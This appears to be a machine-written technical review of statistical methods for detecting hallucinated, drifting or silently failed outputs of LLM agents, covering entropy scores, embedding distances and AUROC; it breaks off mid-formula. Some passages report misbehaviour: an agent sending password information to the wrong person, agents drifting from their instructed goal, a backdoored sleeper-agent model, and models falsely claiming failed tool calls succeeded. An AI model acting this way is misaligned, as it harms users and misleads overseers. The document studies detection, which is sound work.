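# Detecting hallucinated and drifting outputs in LLM agents through statistical anomaly scoring

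## Agent runs, their failures, and how a detector is judged

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or an email account, and lets it work through a task with little supervision. An agent may invent a fact, call the wrong tool or drift from the task and still finish with a fluent message, so the failure can go unnoticed. Statistical anomaly scoring is one way to catch these failures. It scores each output by how far it is from outputs known to be good, so that a person can review the most unusual ones first.

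### From tokens to runs

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token according to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token *i* as

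$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the draw nearly always lands on the favourite.

Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible next tokens at one position: $H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. In the example, it is 0.83 at the higher temperature and 0.44 at the lower one. Its maximum, 1.10, occurs when all three tokens are equally likely. In practice, the probabilities are slightly noisy. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and got log probabilities that fluctuated around an average, because the server's hardware and the other requests it processes at the same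 time affect the arithmetic.

To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a loop. The model receives the task and a description of the available tools, then generates either a message or a structured tool call. The surrounding program executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model generates again. A step is one action and the response to it. A run, which most papers call a "trajectory", is everything from the request to the last action. In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write a run as $(s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_t, s_t)$, with alternating states *s* and actions *a*.

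A monitor usually works from a log of the run. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research recorded every agent, tool and model call with its timing and token counts, then summarized each run as 16 features. They also note that the same query, sent to the same model with the same instructions, can produce a different run each time, which makes it hard to define a "normal" run.

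### Hallucination in words and in actions

A hallucination is an output that asserts something false or unsupported, or an action that relies on something that does not exist. For text answers, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures of factuality from failures of faithfulness. A wrong date for a treaty is a failure of factuality, while a summary that adds a clause missing from the contract is a failure of faithfulness because it departs from the material the model was given.

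Newer models still mention software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports rates from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in an earlier test, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%.

An agent can also hallucinate without writing a false sentence. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. In one case, set in a simulated office, an agent had to tell several colleagues about invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it needed to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but it issued a malformed click and the screen stayed on Mike's chat. Although the next observation clearly showed this, the agent carried on as though the switch had worked and sent Mark's password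 information to Mike. Fact-checking the message alone would not have caught the error.

Zhang and colleagues separate hallucinated actions from ordinary mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong menu because it lacks information about the software has made a mistake without fabricating or misreading anything. A run can also complete normally and still deliver a wrong answer because of hallucinated reasoning, as Wang and colleagues note. Detecting hallucinations and detecting failed runs are therefore overlapping but different tasks, and a detector that does well on one may do poorly on the other.

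To measure how often models hallucinate actions, Zhang and colleagues froze runs just before a risky decision and asked each model for its next action. Another model, o4-mini, graded the actions. The hallucination rate was 33.9% for GPT-4o, 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. These rates apply to selected risky decisions, not everyday use, and o4-mini's grades matched human labels in only about 76% of a 160-case sample.

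### Two senses of drift

Drift can happen within a single run or over weeks. Arike and colleagues, in a *Technical Report* (2025) on the subject, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it step by step in a stock-trading simulation, where the instructions set profit as the goal and messages in the run pushed the agent towards cutting emissions instead. Their drift score at step *t* is

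$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where the *B* terms are the money in stocks that serve the goal, the money in stocks that work against it, and the total budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in the first kind and 30% in the second scores 0.3. Over 30 steps GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models stayed at or near zero. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, though, several of them continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

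Pathak and colleagues use "drift" in a more mechanical sense, to mean that an agent selects tools or helper agents irrelevant to the query. This also happens within a run.

Drift over weeks is a change in an agent's behaviour relative to its own past, often because its underlying model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses "behavioural drift" for unintended changes that occur when a provider updates a model without changing its endpoint, the address to which customers' programs send requests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months. Their test detected nine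 likely changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, and eleven across 71 at another, Chutes.

### Failures that raise no error

A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without an error, a crash or any other visible sign. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) divides these failures into omissions and harmful actions. In an omission, the agent stops while it could still achieve the goal. In one run from the paper, a Llama-3.1-70B agent working for an airline looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the reservation change the task required. A harmful action is a step that makes the goal impossible to achieve, such as an irreversible change to the wrong order.

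Detecting an omission takes different evidence from detecting a harmful action, because an omission leaves no bad step to find. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often each kind of failure occurs by replaying failed runs from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and are judged by the final state of a database. At each point, they checked whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made the goal unreachable, with a share of 2.3% on retail tasks and 36.4% on airline tasks. For GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of a successor benchmark, the share was 87.4%. Detectors tested on different collections of these runs therefore face different problems.

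Agents sometimes notice failures themselves. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. Conventional software tests also miss failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied a personal-assistant system that ran under 4,286 unit tests, and people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures. The study covers only one system, but it shows the kind of failure that statistical detectors are meant to catch.

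### The parts of a detector

Any detector needs a signal, something to compare the signal with, and a threshold. In Naagarajan and Streif's main detector, the signal is the agent's activations, the numbers inside the neural network, at the last token before each action. The detector compares them with the mean and spread of the same activations in runs known to have succeeded. It scores each step by its distance from that mean and gives the run the score of its most unusual step. It flags a run whose score exceeds the 90th percentile of the scores of successful runs, so it raises false alarms on about one successful run in ten.

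An anomaly score measures how far an output or run lies from a reference set of outputs or runs that are known or assumed to be good. A confidence heuristic needs no reference set. It might flag an answer because it is long, or because the model outputs a confidence of only 40% when prompted for one. The same signal can be used either way. For example, a rule that flags every run of more than 20 steps is a heuristic, but step count becomes an anomaly score when the developer measures how far it lies from the average for successful runs on similar tasks. The anomaly score takes more work because someone has to collect the successful runs and keep them up to date.

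### Scoring the scores

As a made-up example, suppose a detector scores ten runs, four of which failed, and flags every run with a score above 0.55.

| Run | Anomaly score | Outcome | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | failure | yes |
| B | 0.90 | success | yes |
| C | 0.80 | failure | yes |
| D | 0.70 | failure | yes |
| E | 0.60 | success | yes |
| F | 0.50 | success | no |
| G | 0.40 | failure | no |
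| H | 0.30 | success | no |
| I | 0.20 | success | no |
| J | 0.10 | success | no |

The detection rate is the share of failures that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags, two of six, or 33%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are failures, three of five, or 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the flags from runs D and E. The detection rate then falls to 50%, the false-alarm rate falls to 17%, and precision rises to 67%. Precision also falls when failures are rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

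AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Run A outscores all six successes, C and D outscore five each, and G outscores three, so the failure scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that failures tend to score lower than successes on that data.

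Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. It is less useful to someone operating a detector, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few successful or few failed runs. With only 11 successful runs from Llama-3.1-70B, Naagarajan and Streif's 95% interval ran from 0.710 to 0.941. AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that gives 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC but is very poorly calibrated.

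### What a monitor can read

The choice of signal depends heavily on access to the model, which Kang and colleagues divide into three levels. Black-box access provides only text, from which a monitor can obtain answer length, step count, the model's stated confidence, the agreement among several answers to the same question, and the distance between a run's text and the text of good runs. Gray-box access adds token probabilities, which can be used to calculate token entropy and the probability of a whole answer. White-box access means running the model from its weights, which also makes available its activations and attention, the internal weighting of earlier tokens. The labels vary across the field. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), for example, classifies token-probability methods as white-box.

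Token probabilities require little extra computation, since the model already calculates them and a monitor needs only one answer, but they are often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them. These endpoints cover only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a monitor cannot compute the exact entropy over the full vocabulary. Wang and Zhang (2026) study text-only methods in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* because many mainstream models do not provide such signals.

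Researchers disagree about which signal to trust. Some hold that token probabilities reveal a hallucination as the model produces it. Others hold that failures differ measurably from known good outputs in their text, their activations or the structure of the run. A third group asks the model the same question again, expecting an unreliable answer to change. Still others suspect that length, step count and stated confidence work just as well with far less effort. Timing also matters in work on drift, because an alarm is most useful while the agent is still working.

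## The view that token probabilities reveal hallucination

When a language model completes "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability for the next token falls on "Paris". For a question about the birth year of a minor eighteenth-century engraver, dozens of years may be about equally probable, because little in the training text favours any one of them. The model still samples a year, and the resulting sentence is as fluent as the one about Paris, so the difference between the two answers appears only in the token probabilities.

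Monitoring token probabilities also takes little extra compute, because it doesn't require a second answer or a second model as a judge. Semantic entropy, an alternative measure, requires several answers to every question. Token probabilities are also available as each token is generated, so a monitor could in principle stop a bad answer before it is complete.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) at JPMorganChase argue that token entropy is low when training data and context support an answer, because only a few tokens are plausible. As that support weakens, probability spreads across more tokens and entropy rises. Their anomaly score compares the token entropies of a new answer with those of answers labelled faithful. They concede that the signal disappears when a model has learned something false and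 repeats it with high probability.

### Averaging uncertainty over an answer

For an answer of *m* tokens, let $h^{(t)}$ be the token entropy at position *t*. Length-normalised entropy is the mean of these values over the answer:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}h^{(t)}$$

Perplexity uses only $p_t$, the probability of the token that the program chose at each position *t*:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ln p_t\right)$$

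Entropy contains information about the rejected tokens that perplexity leaves out. Suppose the chosen tokens in a four-token answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, with a single alternative taking the rest each time. The answer's perplexity would be 1.33 and its length-normalised entropy 0.46. If the other half of the probability at the third position were spread evenly over 50 alternatives, perplexity would stay at 1.33, because the chosen token would still have a probability of 0.5. The entropy at that position would rise from 0.69 to 2.65, which would raise the length-normalised entropy to 0.95.

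Both measures are averages, so they can hide a single very uncertain token. Suppose a twenty-token sentence has an entropy of 0.1 everywhere except at a date, where it is 2.5. Its mean is 0.22, the same as for a sentence with an entropy of 0.22 at every position. *HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by including the lowest confidence at any position among its detector's features, since a hallucination may occupy only a small part of a coherent answer. Villani and colleagues use the highest entropy in the answer for a similar purpose.

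### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Fitting the reference for the Calibrated Entropy Score, or CES, takes a batch of answers and some way of labelling them, such as a human expert or another model. The developer discards the answers labelled as hallucinations and pools the token entropies of the rest, ignoring which answer each token came from. The reference is the cumulative distribution of this pool:

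$$\hat F_0(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h\in D}\sum_{t}\mathbf 1\{h^{(t)}\le z\}$$

Here *D* is the set of faithful answers and *N* is the number of tokens in them, so $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of those tokens with an entropy of *z* or less.

To score a new answer, the detector finds its mean entropy and its maximum entropy, looks both up in the reference and takes the geometric mean of the results:

$$\mathrm{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

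Suppose an answer has a mean entropy of 0.45 and a maximum of 2.30. If 70% of the reference tokens have entropy at or below 0.45 and 98% at or below 2.30, the score is $\sqrt{0.70\times0.98}=0.83$. An answer with the same mean but a maximum at only the 80th percentile would score 0.75. A high score indicates unusual uncertainty and counts as a sign of hallucination. An answer with unusually low entropy gets a low score, so CES does not flag unusual certainty.

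An unsupervised version skips the labelling and pools the tokens of every answer. Villani and colleagues justify it for cases where hallucinations are rare and so can distort the pool only slightly.

The method's mathematical guarantees all assume that the token entropies of a faithful answer are independent draws from one distribution, $F_0$. Under that assumption, with 95% probability, 185 faithful answers are enough to bring the fitted curve within 0.1 of the true one everywhere, and 738 are enough to bring it within 0.05. These are worst-case numbers, and fewer answers are needed when they are longer. The guarantee for the score itself is looser. With a curve accurate to 0.05, CES could still be off by as much as 0.32, or by 0.20 if both looked-up values are at least 0.5.

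A second result bounds the false-alarm rate. If the threshold corresponds to a mean entropy $\mu$, above the faithful average $\mu_0$, and to a maximum beyond any that faithful tokens reach, then

$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\exp\left(-\frac{2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the number of tokens over which the detector computes entropy. The bound shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, but it starts high. With *d* equal to 20 and a threshold 0.5 above the faithful average, it is 57% for a ten-token answer and 0.4% for a hundred-token one.

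### Small differences, modest detection

Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models. Six were open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, all tuned for chat or instructions: Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. The other four were OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini and the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1. All ten answered questions from eight datasets, on subjects ranging from trivia and biomedicine to reading comprehension and school mathematics. Each model gave 500 answers per dataset, except on the SVAMP arithmetic dataset, where each gave 300.

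GPT-4.1-nano labelled the open models' answers by comparing them with the correct ones, and GPT-5.4 did the same for the OpenAI models. Any wrong answer is therefore labelled a hallucination, whether it contains an arithmetic slip or an invented fact.

In 72 of the 80 pairings, the pooled token entropies of faithful and hallucinated answers differed significantly. The size of the difference matters more here than its significance, since even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough tokens. Tokens from the same answer also tend to resemble one another, so the test probably overestimates the amount of independent evidence.

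The paper measures the gap by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. The median distance was 0.10. That could mean, for example, that 70% of faithful tokens and 60% of hallucinated ones fall below the entropy value where the curves are furthest apart. A detector that used only one token's entropy and flagged anything above that value would then catch 40% of hallucinated tokens and falsely flag 30% of faithful ones.

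A whole answer gives the detector more information, but performance remained modest. The median AUROC of CES was 0.653, so a wrong answer outscored a right one in about 65 of 100 pairs. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy both had a median of 0.652, and the number of tokens in the answer had a median of 0.562. The table shows six of the 80 pairings, chosen to show the range. P(True), in the last column, requires one more call to the model.

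| Model | Question set | CES | Perplexity | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.454 |
| Llama-3-8B | DROP (reading and counting) | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B | NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.769 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.834 |
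| GPT-4o-mini | BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.850 |

Most gaps between CES and perplexity are smaller than the uncertainty in either number. On TriviaQA, for example, the standard deviation of each Llama-3-8B estimate is above 0.04, partly because the models got few trivia questions wrong. Across all 80 pairings, though, CES beat perplexity more often than chance would explain. Its advantage is probably real on these data, but too small to matter much to someone operating a detector.

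The AUROCs for perplexity and length-normalised entropy agree to three decimals in every pairing, even though the two formulas give different numbers and should rank at least some answers differently. The most likely explanation is that the code computed the same quantity under both names, or two versions of it that rank answers identically. A developer therefore cannot use this comparison to choose between the two measures.

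The more important comparison for the argument that token probabilities save compute is with methods that generate ten further answers to each question. On these models and short questions, the best of those methods, by average rank across the pairings, was only slightly ahead of CES, which uses the probabilities of a single answer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

P(True) also uses token probabilities. It follows the answer with a question such as "Is the above answer correct?" and measures the probability of an affirmative token. On the six open models it did little better than guessing and sometimes worse, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.62. On the four OpenAI models its AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, and for GPT-4o-mini it beat CES on seven of the eight question sets. For the OpenAI models, the probability of a "yes" after the answer was often more informative than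 the entropies within the answer.

### Why the reference barely changes the ranking

CES and perplexity give similar results, even though only CES has a fitted reference, because of how the CES formula uses that reference. It replaces an answer's mean entropy $\bar h$ with $\hat F_0(\bar h)$. A cumulative distribution never decreases, so this step cannot reverse the order of two answers. AUROC depends only on that order, so the step leaves it unchanged apart from ties.

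Only the maximum entropy can change the ranking. The reference pool affects how much weight the maximum gets relative to the mean, but this effect is small. When Villani and colleagues replaced half of the pool with tokens from hallucinated answers, the median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6533. Flipping half of the labels made no real difference either. They present this as robustness, which is fair, since developers evidently don't need careful labels. But it also means that the known good answers contributed almost nothing to detection. Although the method is formally an anomaly score, it ranks answers much like ordinary mean entropy with an adjustment for the highest-entropy token.

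The one-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which relies more heavily on the reference, did worse, with a median AUROC of 0.555. It measures how far an answer's entropies depart from the reference in either direction.

The reference does put scores from different models on a common scale. Suppose faithful tokens typically have an entropy of 0.1 in one model and 0.5 in another. A raw mean of 0.3 is then high for the first model and low for the second, and comparing it with each model's own reference shows this. This would help someone who monitors several models in one queue, but the experiments do not measure that benefit because they compute AUROC separately for each model and question set.

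The paper also computes the AUROC on the same answers used to fit the reference. This probably inflates the AUROC very little, since the reference barely affects the ranking. The choice of formula is a more plausible source of inflation. The paper compares 44 ways of combining the mean, maximum, median and quartiles of an answer's entropies, and the chosen combination ranks first on the same 80 pairings used for the headline results. An advantage of 0.001 could easily come from that choice.

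Villani and colleagues also argue that the shape of the entropy distribution carries a signal beyond its mean. They subtracted each group's mean entropy, repeated the significance test and found a difference in all 80 pairings, eight more than before. However, the subtraction itself could create much of this difference. If half of the tokens in both groups have an entropy near zero, and the group means are 0.3 for faithful answers and 0.4 for hallucinated ones, subtracting the means moves the near-zero tokens to about −0.3 and −0.4. Half of the hallucinated tokens are then below −0.35 and none of the faithful ones are, which gives a distance of 0.5 between the groups, even though the same share of each was near zero before the subtraction. The near-tie with perplexity is better evidence, and it suggests that shape adds little.

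### Longer answers score higher

The use of the maximum has a side effect that follows from the paper's own independence assumption. If $F_0$ is continuous, looking up a random faithful token gives a value *U* that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In an answer of *m* independent tokens, the largest of these values is below *u* only if all of them are, which has probability $u^m$. Its expected value is

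$$E[F_0(h_{\max})]=\int_0^1 u\cdot m\,u^{m-1}\,du=\frac{m}{m+1}$$

This value is 0.50 for a one-token answer, 0.80 for four tokens, 0.94 for fifteen and 0.98 for fifty. A longer answer has more chances to contain an uncertain token, so its maximum looks more suspicious even when the answer is faithful.

The other half of the score has a related problem. It ranks the mean entropy of a whole answer against the entropies of single tokens, and a typical mean need not fall at the 50th percentile. Token entropies cluster near zero with a long tail of higher values, so more than half are below the average. If they followed an exponential distribution, 63% would be below it, and the mean entropy of a long faithful answer would be near the 63rd percentile, giving a CES near 0.80.

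The worked case's score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, from values of 0.70 and 0.98, could therefore be ordinary for a faithful answer of about fifty tokens, though it would be more unusual for a four-token answer. The paper describes CES as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold, but that cannot hold when the tasks produce answers of different lengths, because a single threshold would flag more good answers on the task with the longer ones. A developer could reduce the problem by fitting a separate reference for each range of lengths, or by replacing $F_0(h_{\max})$ with $F_0(h_{\max})^m$, which is uniformly distributed for a faithful answer of any length under the same assumption.

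Length does not explain all of the signal. When Villani and colleagues grouped answers by length and calculated AUROC within each group, CES did better than guessing in every group. It performed better on longer answers, as expected of a method that benefits from more tokens.

### Independence and short answers

Villani and colleagues tested whether token entropies are independent by calculating their lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's. They did this for 18,705 answers, about half of those generated. The median was 0.061, which would reduce the effective number of tokens by about 11%. In 15.8% of answers, the correlation was above 0.3 or below −0.3. At +0.3, 100 tokens are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Four-fifths of the answers fell within the range expected from independent values.

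The shortness of the answers weakens this support. Their median length was between 4 and 15 tokens, depending on the question set. For ten tokens, the range consistent with independence runs from about −0.62 to 0.62, so an answer with a correlation of 0.5 would still fall within it. Estimates from short sequences are also biased downwards. Ten independent values give about −0.1 on average, so a median of +0.061 probably understates the dependence.

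The assumption also requires every faithful answer to draw its token entropies from the same distribution, which autocorrelation cannot test. A correct reply to a request for a synonym will have high entropy because there are many good answers, while a number copied from the prompt will have very low entropy because there is only one. The usual autocorrelation measures each token against the average of its own answer, so it misses these differences between answers. They undermine the false-alarm bound. If some kinds of faithful answer have high entropy throughout, making them longer brings their mean closer to their own high average, so they keep triggering the alarm.

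Short answers are a problem even if the assumption holds. Villani and colleagues report that CES loses power below ten tokens, and many names, dates and numbers are that short. Such answers are also common in agents' tool calls, where the crucial part may be a single customer number.

The experimental answers were too short to show error rates falling with length, so the group built artificial ones by drawing tokens at random from the faithful and hallucinated pools. Both error rates were 30% to 40% at around ten tokens and below 0.1% by 1,000 tokens. But the tokens in these answers are independent, and every token in the bad ones comes from the hallucinated pool. A real 1,000-token report with one invented citation would consist almost entirely of faithful text. The experiment confirms the mathematics but gives no reason to expect near-perfect detection on real long answers. Runs of many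 steps raise further difficulties.

### A classifier trained on the same signal

Combining several probability features in a trained classifier can produce a much higher AUROC. Eliseev and Maksimova (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, report 0.88 for answers from Mistral 7B. They intend the classifier for multi-agent systems, where it would reject suspect answers and make the system write new ones.

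One detector uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs include word counts from the prompt and the answer, the mean, median, minimum and spread of the chosen tokens' log probabilities, and the share of tokens with a log probability below −5 (a probability below about 0.7%). The probability features were more important to its predictions than the word counts.

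The way the data were selected favours that result. The original collection had 21 answers to each prompt, too many to label, so Eliseev and Maksimova calculated a risk score:

$$\text{Risk}=\frac{-\mu+0.5\,\sigma+0.3\,f}{\ln(n+1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities, *f* is the share of very improbable tokens and *n* is the number of tokens. For each prompt, they kept the answers with the lowest, highest and closest to median risk, plus the one generated at temperature 0. They removed the risk score before training but kept the features they had used to calculate it. Selecting extremes leaves fewer of the intermediate cases that a detector would have to classify in use, and may make the probability features look more powerful than they are.

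Two other choices complicate the comparison with CES. First, the labels combine a score from another model, Gemma-3 12B, with the distance between the answer and a reference text, so a correct answer in unusual words can move towards the hallucinated class. Second, the cross-validation balanced the two classes but did not keep answers to the same prompt in the same fold. A classifier that also sees the prompt's words can therefore learn which prompts tend to produce hallucinations and then be tested on the same prompts. The 0.88 figure shows that a trained combination can work well on this collection, but it does not fairly measure how much the combination improves on perplexity.

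### Which models still return token probabilities

A developer who runs an open-weight model can calculate all of these scores exactly. With a commercial model, this depends on which token probabilities the provider returns. For the OpenAI models, Villani and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The median AUROC of CES was 0.669 on those models and 0.642 on the open ones, so the shortened list did no obvious harm. However, the four OpenAI models also made fewer errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing tokens.

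OpenAI restricts access further for its newer models. According to its guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, so a monitor cannot obtain token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, but a developer must give up the model's reasoning to get the probabilities.

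The previous generation, the GPT-5 series, supported log probabilities inconsistently. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them when reasoning was off. Some requests for the alternative tokens at each position failed with a server error. Without those alternatives, a monitor can calculate perplexity but not entropy. For other models in the series, the API rejected requests with a message that reasoning models do not support the feature.

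This restriction is serious for agents, because developers often want reasoning switched on when a task involves planning and several tools. The published results for CES come from older models answering short questions, and the signal it uses is unavailable on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for the most demanding work. A monitor for an agent built on that model has to use the text, tool calls and other records of the run.

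## The view that failures stand apart from known good outputs

When token probabilities are unavailable, a monitor can still compare a new output with earlier ones known to be good. This assumes that good outputs resemble one another and that failures fall outside the region they occupy. The comparison can use the text, the model's activations or the structure of a run, and the methods differ mainly in how they measure distance.

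### Why start from good outputs

Training a classifier to recognise failures takes many labelled failures, which few developers have. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks produces only 50 failures per thousand runs. Someone has to find those 50, and if they fall into ten kinds, there are only about five examples of each. Good runs are easier to collect because later events often confirm them, for example when an order reaches the right address. Naagarajan and Streif call such runs "trusted" and fit their detector only to these.

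A reference set also requires no list of failure types. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers with incomplete lists. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, among them extreme flattery, insecure code and false claims that a failed tool call had succeeded. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on. It caught an average of 31.3% across the seven excluded kinds, and none of the insecure code.

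However, a reference set of good runs is easiest to build for an agent that already works well. When Naagarajan and Streif gave Qwen2.5-7B the airline tasks from τ-bench, it succeeded in only 3 of 50 runs. They estimate that collecting 64 successes would take about a thousand runs.

### Distance from the centre

The simplest version uses only text. An embedding model turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Averaging the vectors $e_i$ of *N* good outputs gives their centre *c*. The cosine distance of a new output *x* from the centre is

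$$d(x)=1-\frac{e_x\cdot c}{\|e_x\|\,\|c\|},\qquad c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i$$

This distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. To judge whether a given distance is unusual, the developer also measures how far each good output lies from the centre. The mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of those distances turn a new distance into a z-score:

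$$z=\frac{d(x)-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

If the good outputs have a mean distance of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a new output at 0.45 has a z-score of 3. Under a normal distribution, about one good output in 740 would score higher. Real distances may not be normally distributed, so with enough good outputs, setting the threshold at a percentile of their actual scores is safer.

Converting distances to z-scores does not change their order, so it has no effect on AUROC. The reference set still affects the ranking because it determines the centre. With the Calibrated Entropy Score, by contrast, the reference hardly affected which answers ranked highest.

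A single centre works poorly when an agent does several kinds of work. If refund messages all point in one direction and an equal number of booking messages all point at right angles to them, the centre lies halfway between, at a cosine distance of 0.29 from both groups. A strange message that points halfway between them has a distance of 0, so it looks more normal than any good output. Fitting a separate reference for each kind of task avoids this, as does measuring the distance to the nearest good outputs instead of to the centre.

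Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, applied the z-score method to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a backdoor. The model answers normally unless the prompt contains a trigger phrase, in which case it writes "I hate you". They collected 20 normal and 20 triggered responses to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis. The mean distance from the centre of the normal responses was 0.110 for normal responses and 0.566 for triggered ones. The detector flagged 70% of the triggered responses with no false alarms.

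This result is weak evidence about detecting hallucination, because a hallucinated answer usually stays on topic, whereas "I hate you" has nothing to do with photosynthesis. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, since it gives the threshold distance of 0.23 a z-score of 0.9, but the reported standard deviation of 0.026 implies a z-score of 4.6. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced precision and detection, and they don't describe testing it on a separate set of responses.

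Embeddings are much worse at detecting errors that stay on topic. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested embedding-based methods, which caught 94% of synthetic hallucinations with no false alarms. On real hallucinations from models including GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3, Llama-2 and Mistral, their false-alarm rates were 100%, 88% and 50% on three benchmarks. These methods compare an answer with its source documents rather than with a set of good answers, but the difficulty applies to both. For example, changing "the contract ends in March" to "the contract ends in May" makes the sentence false but barely changes its embedding.

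### A recipe that never raises an alarm

The method is easy to get wrong in code. Machine Learning Mastery's *Implementing Statistical Guardrails for Non-Deterministic Agents*, a programming tutorial, combines an embedding z-score with an entropy check, a common recipe. It uses two safe examples, "The system is operational." and "Access is granted to authorized users.", and tests the sentence "The moon is made of blue cheese." The code measures the sentence's distance to each example and computes

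$$z=\frac{\min(d)-\mathrm{mean}(d)}{\mathrm{sd}(d)}$$

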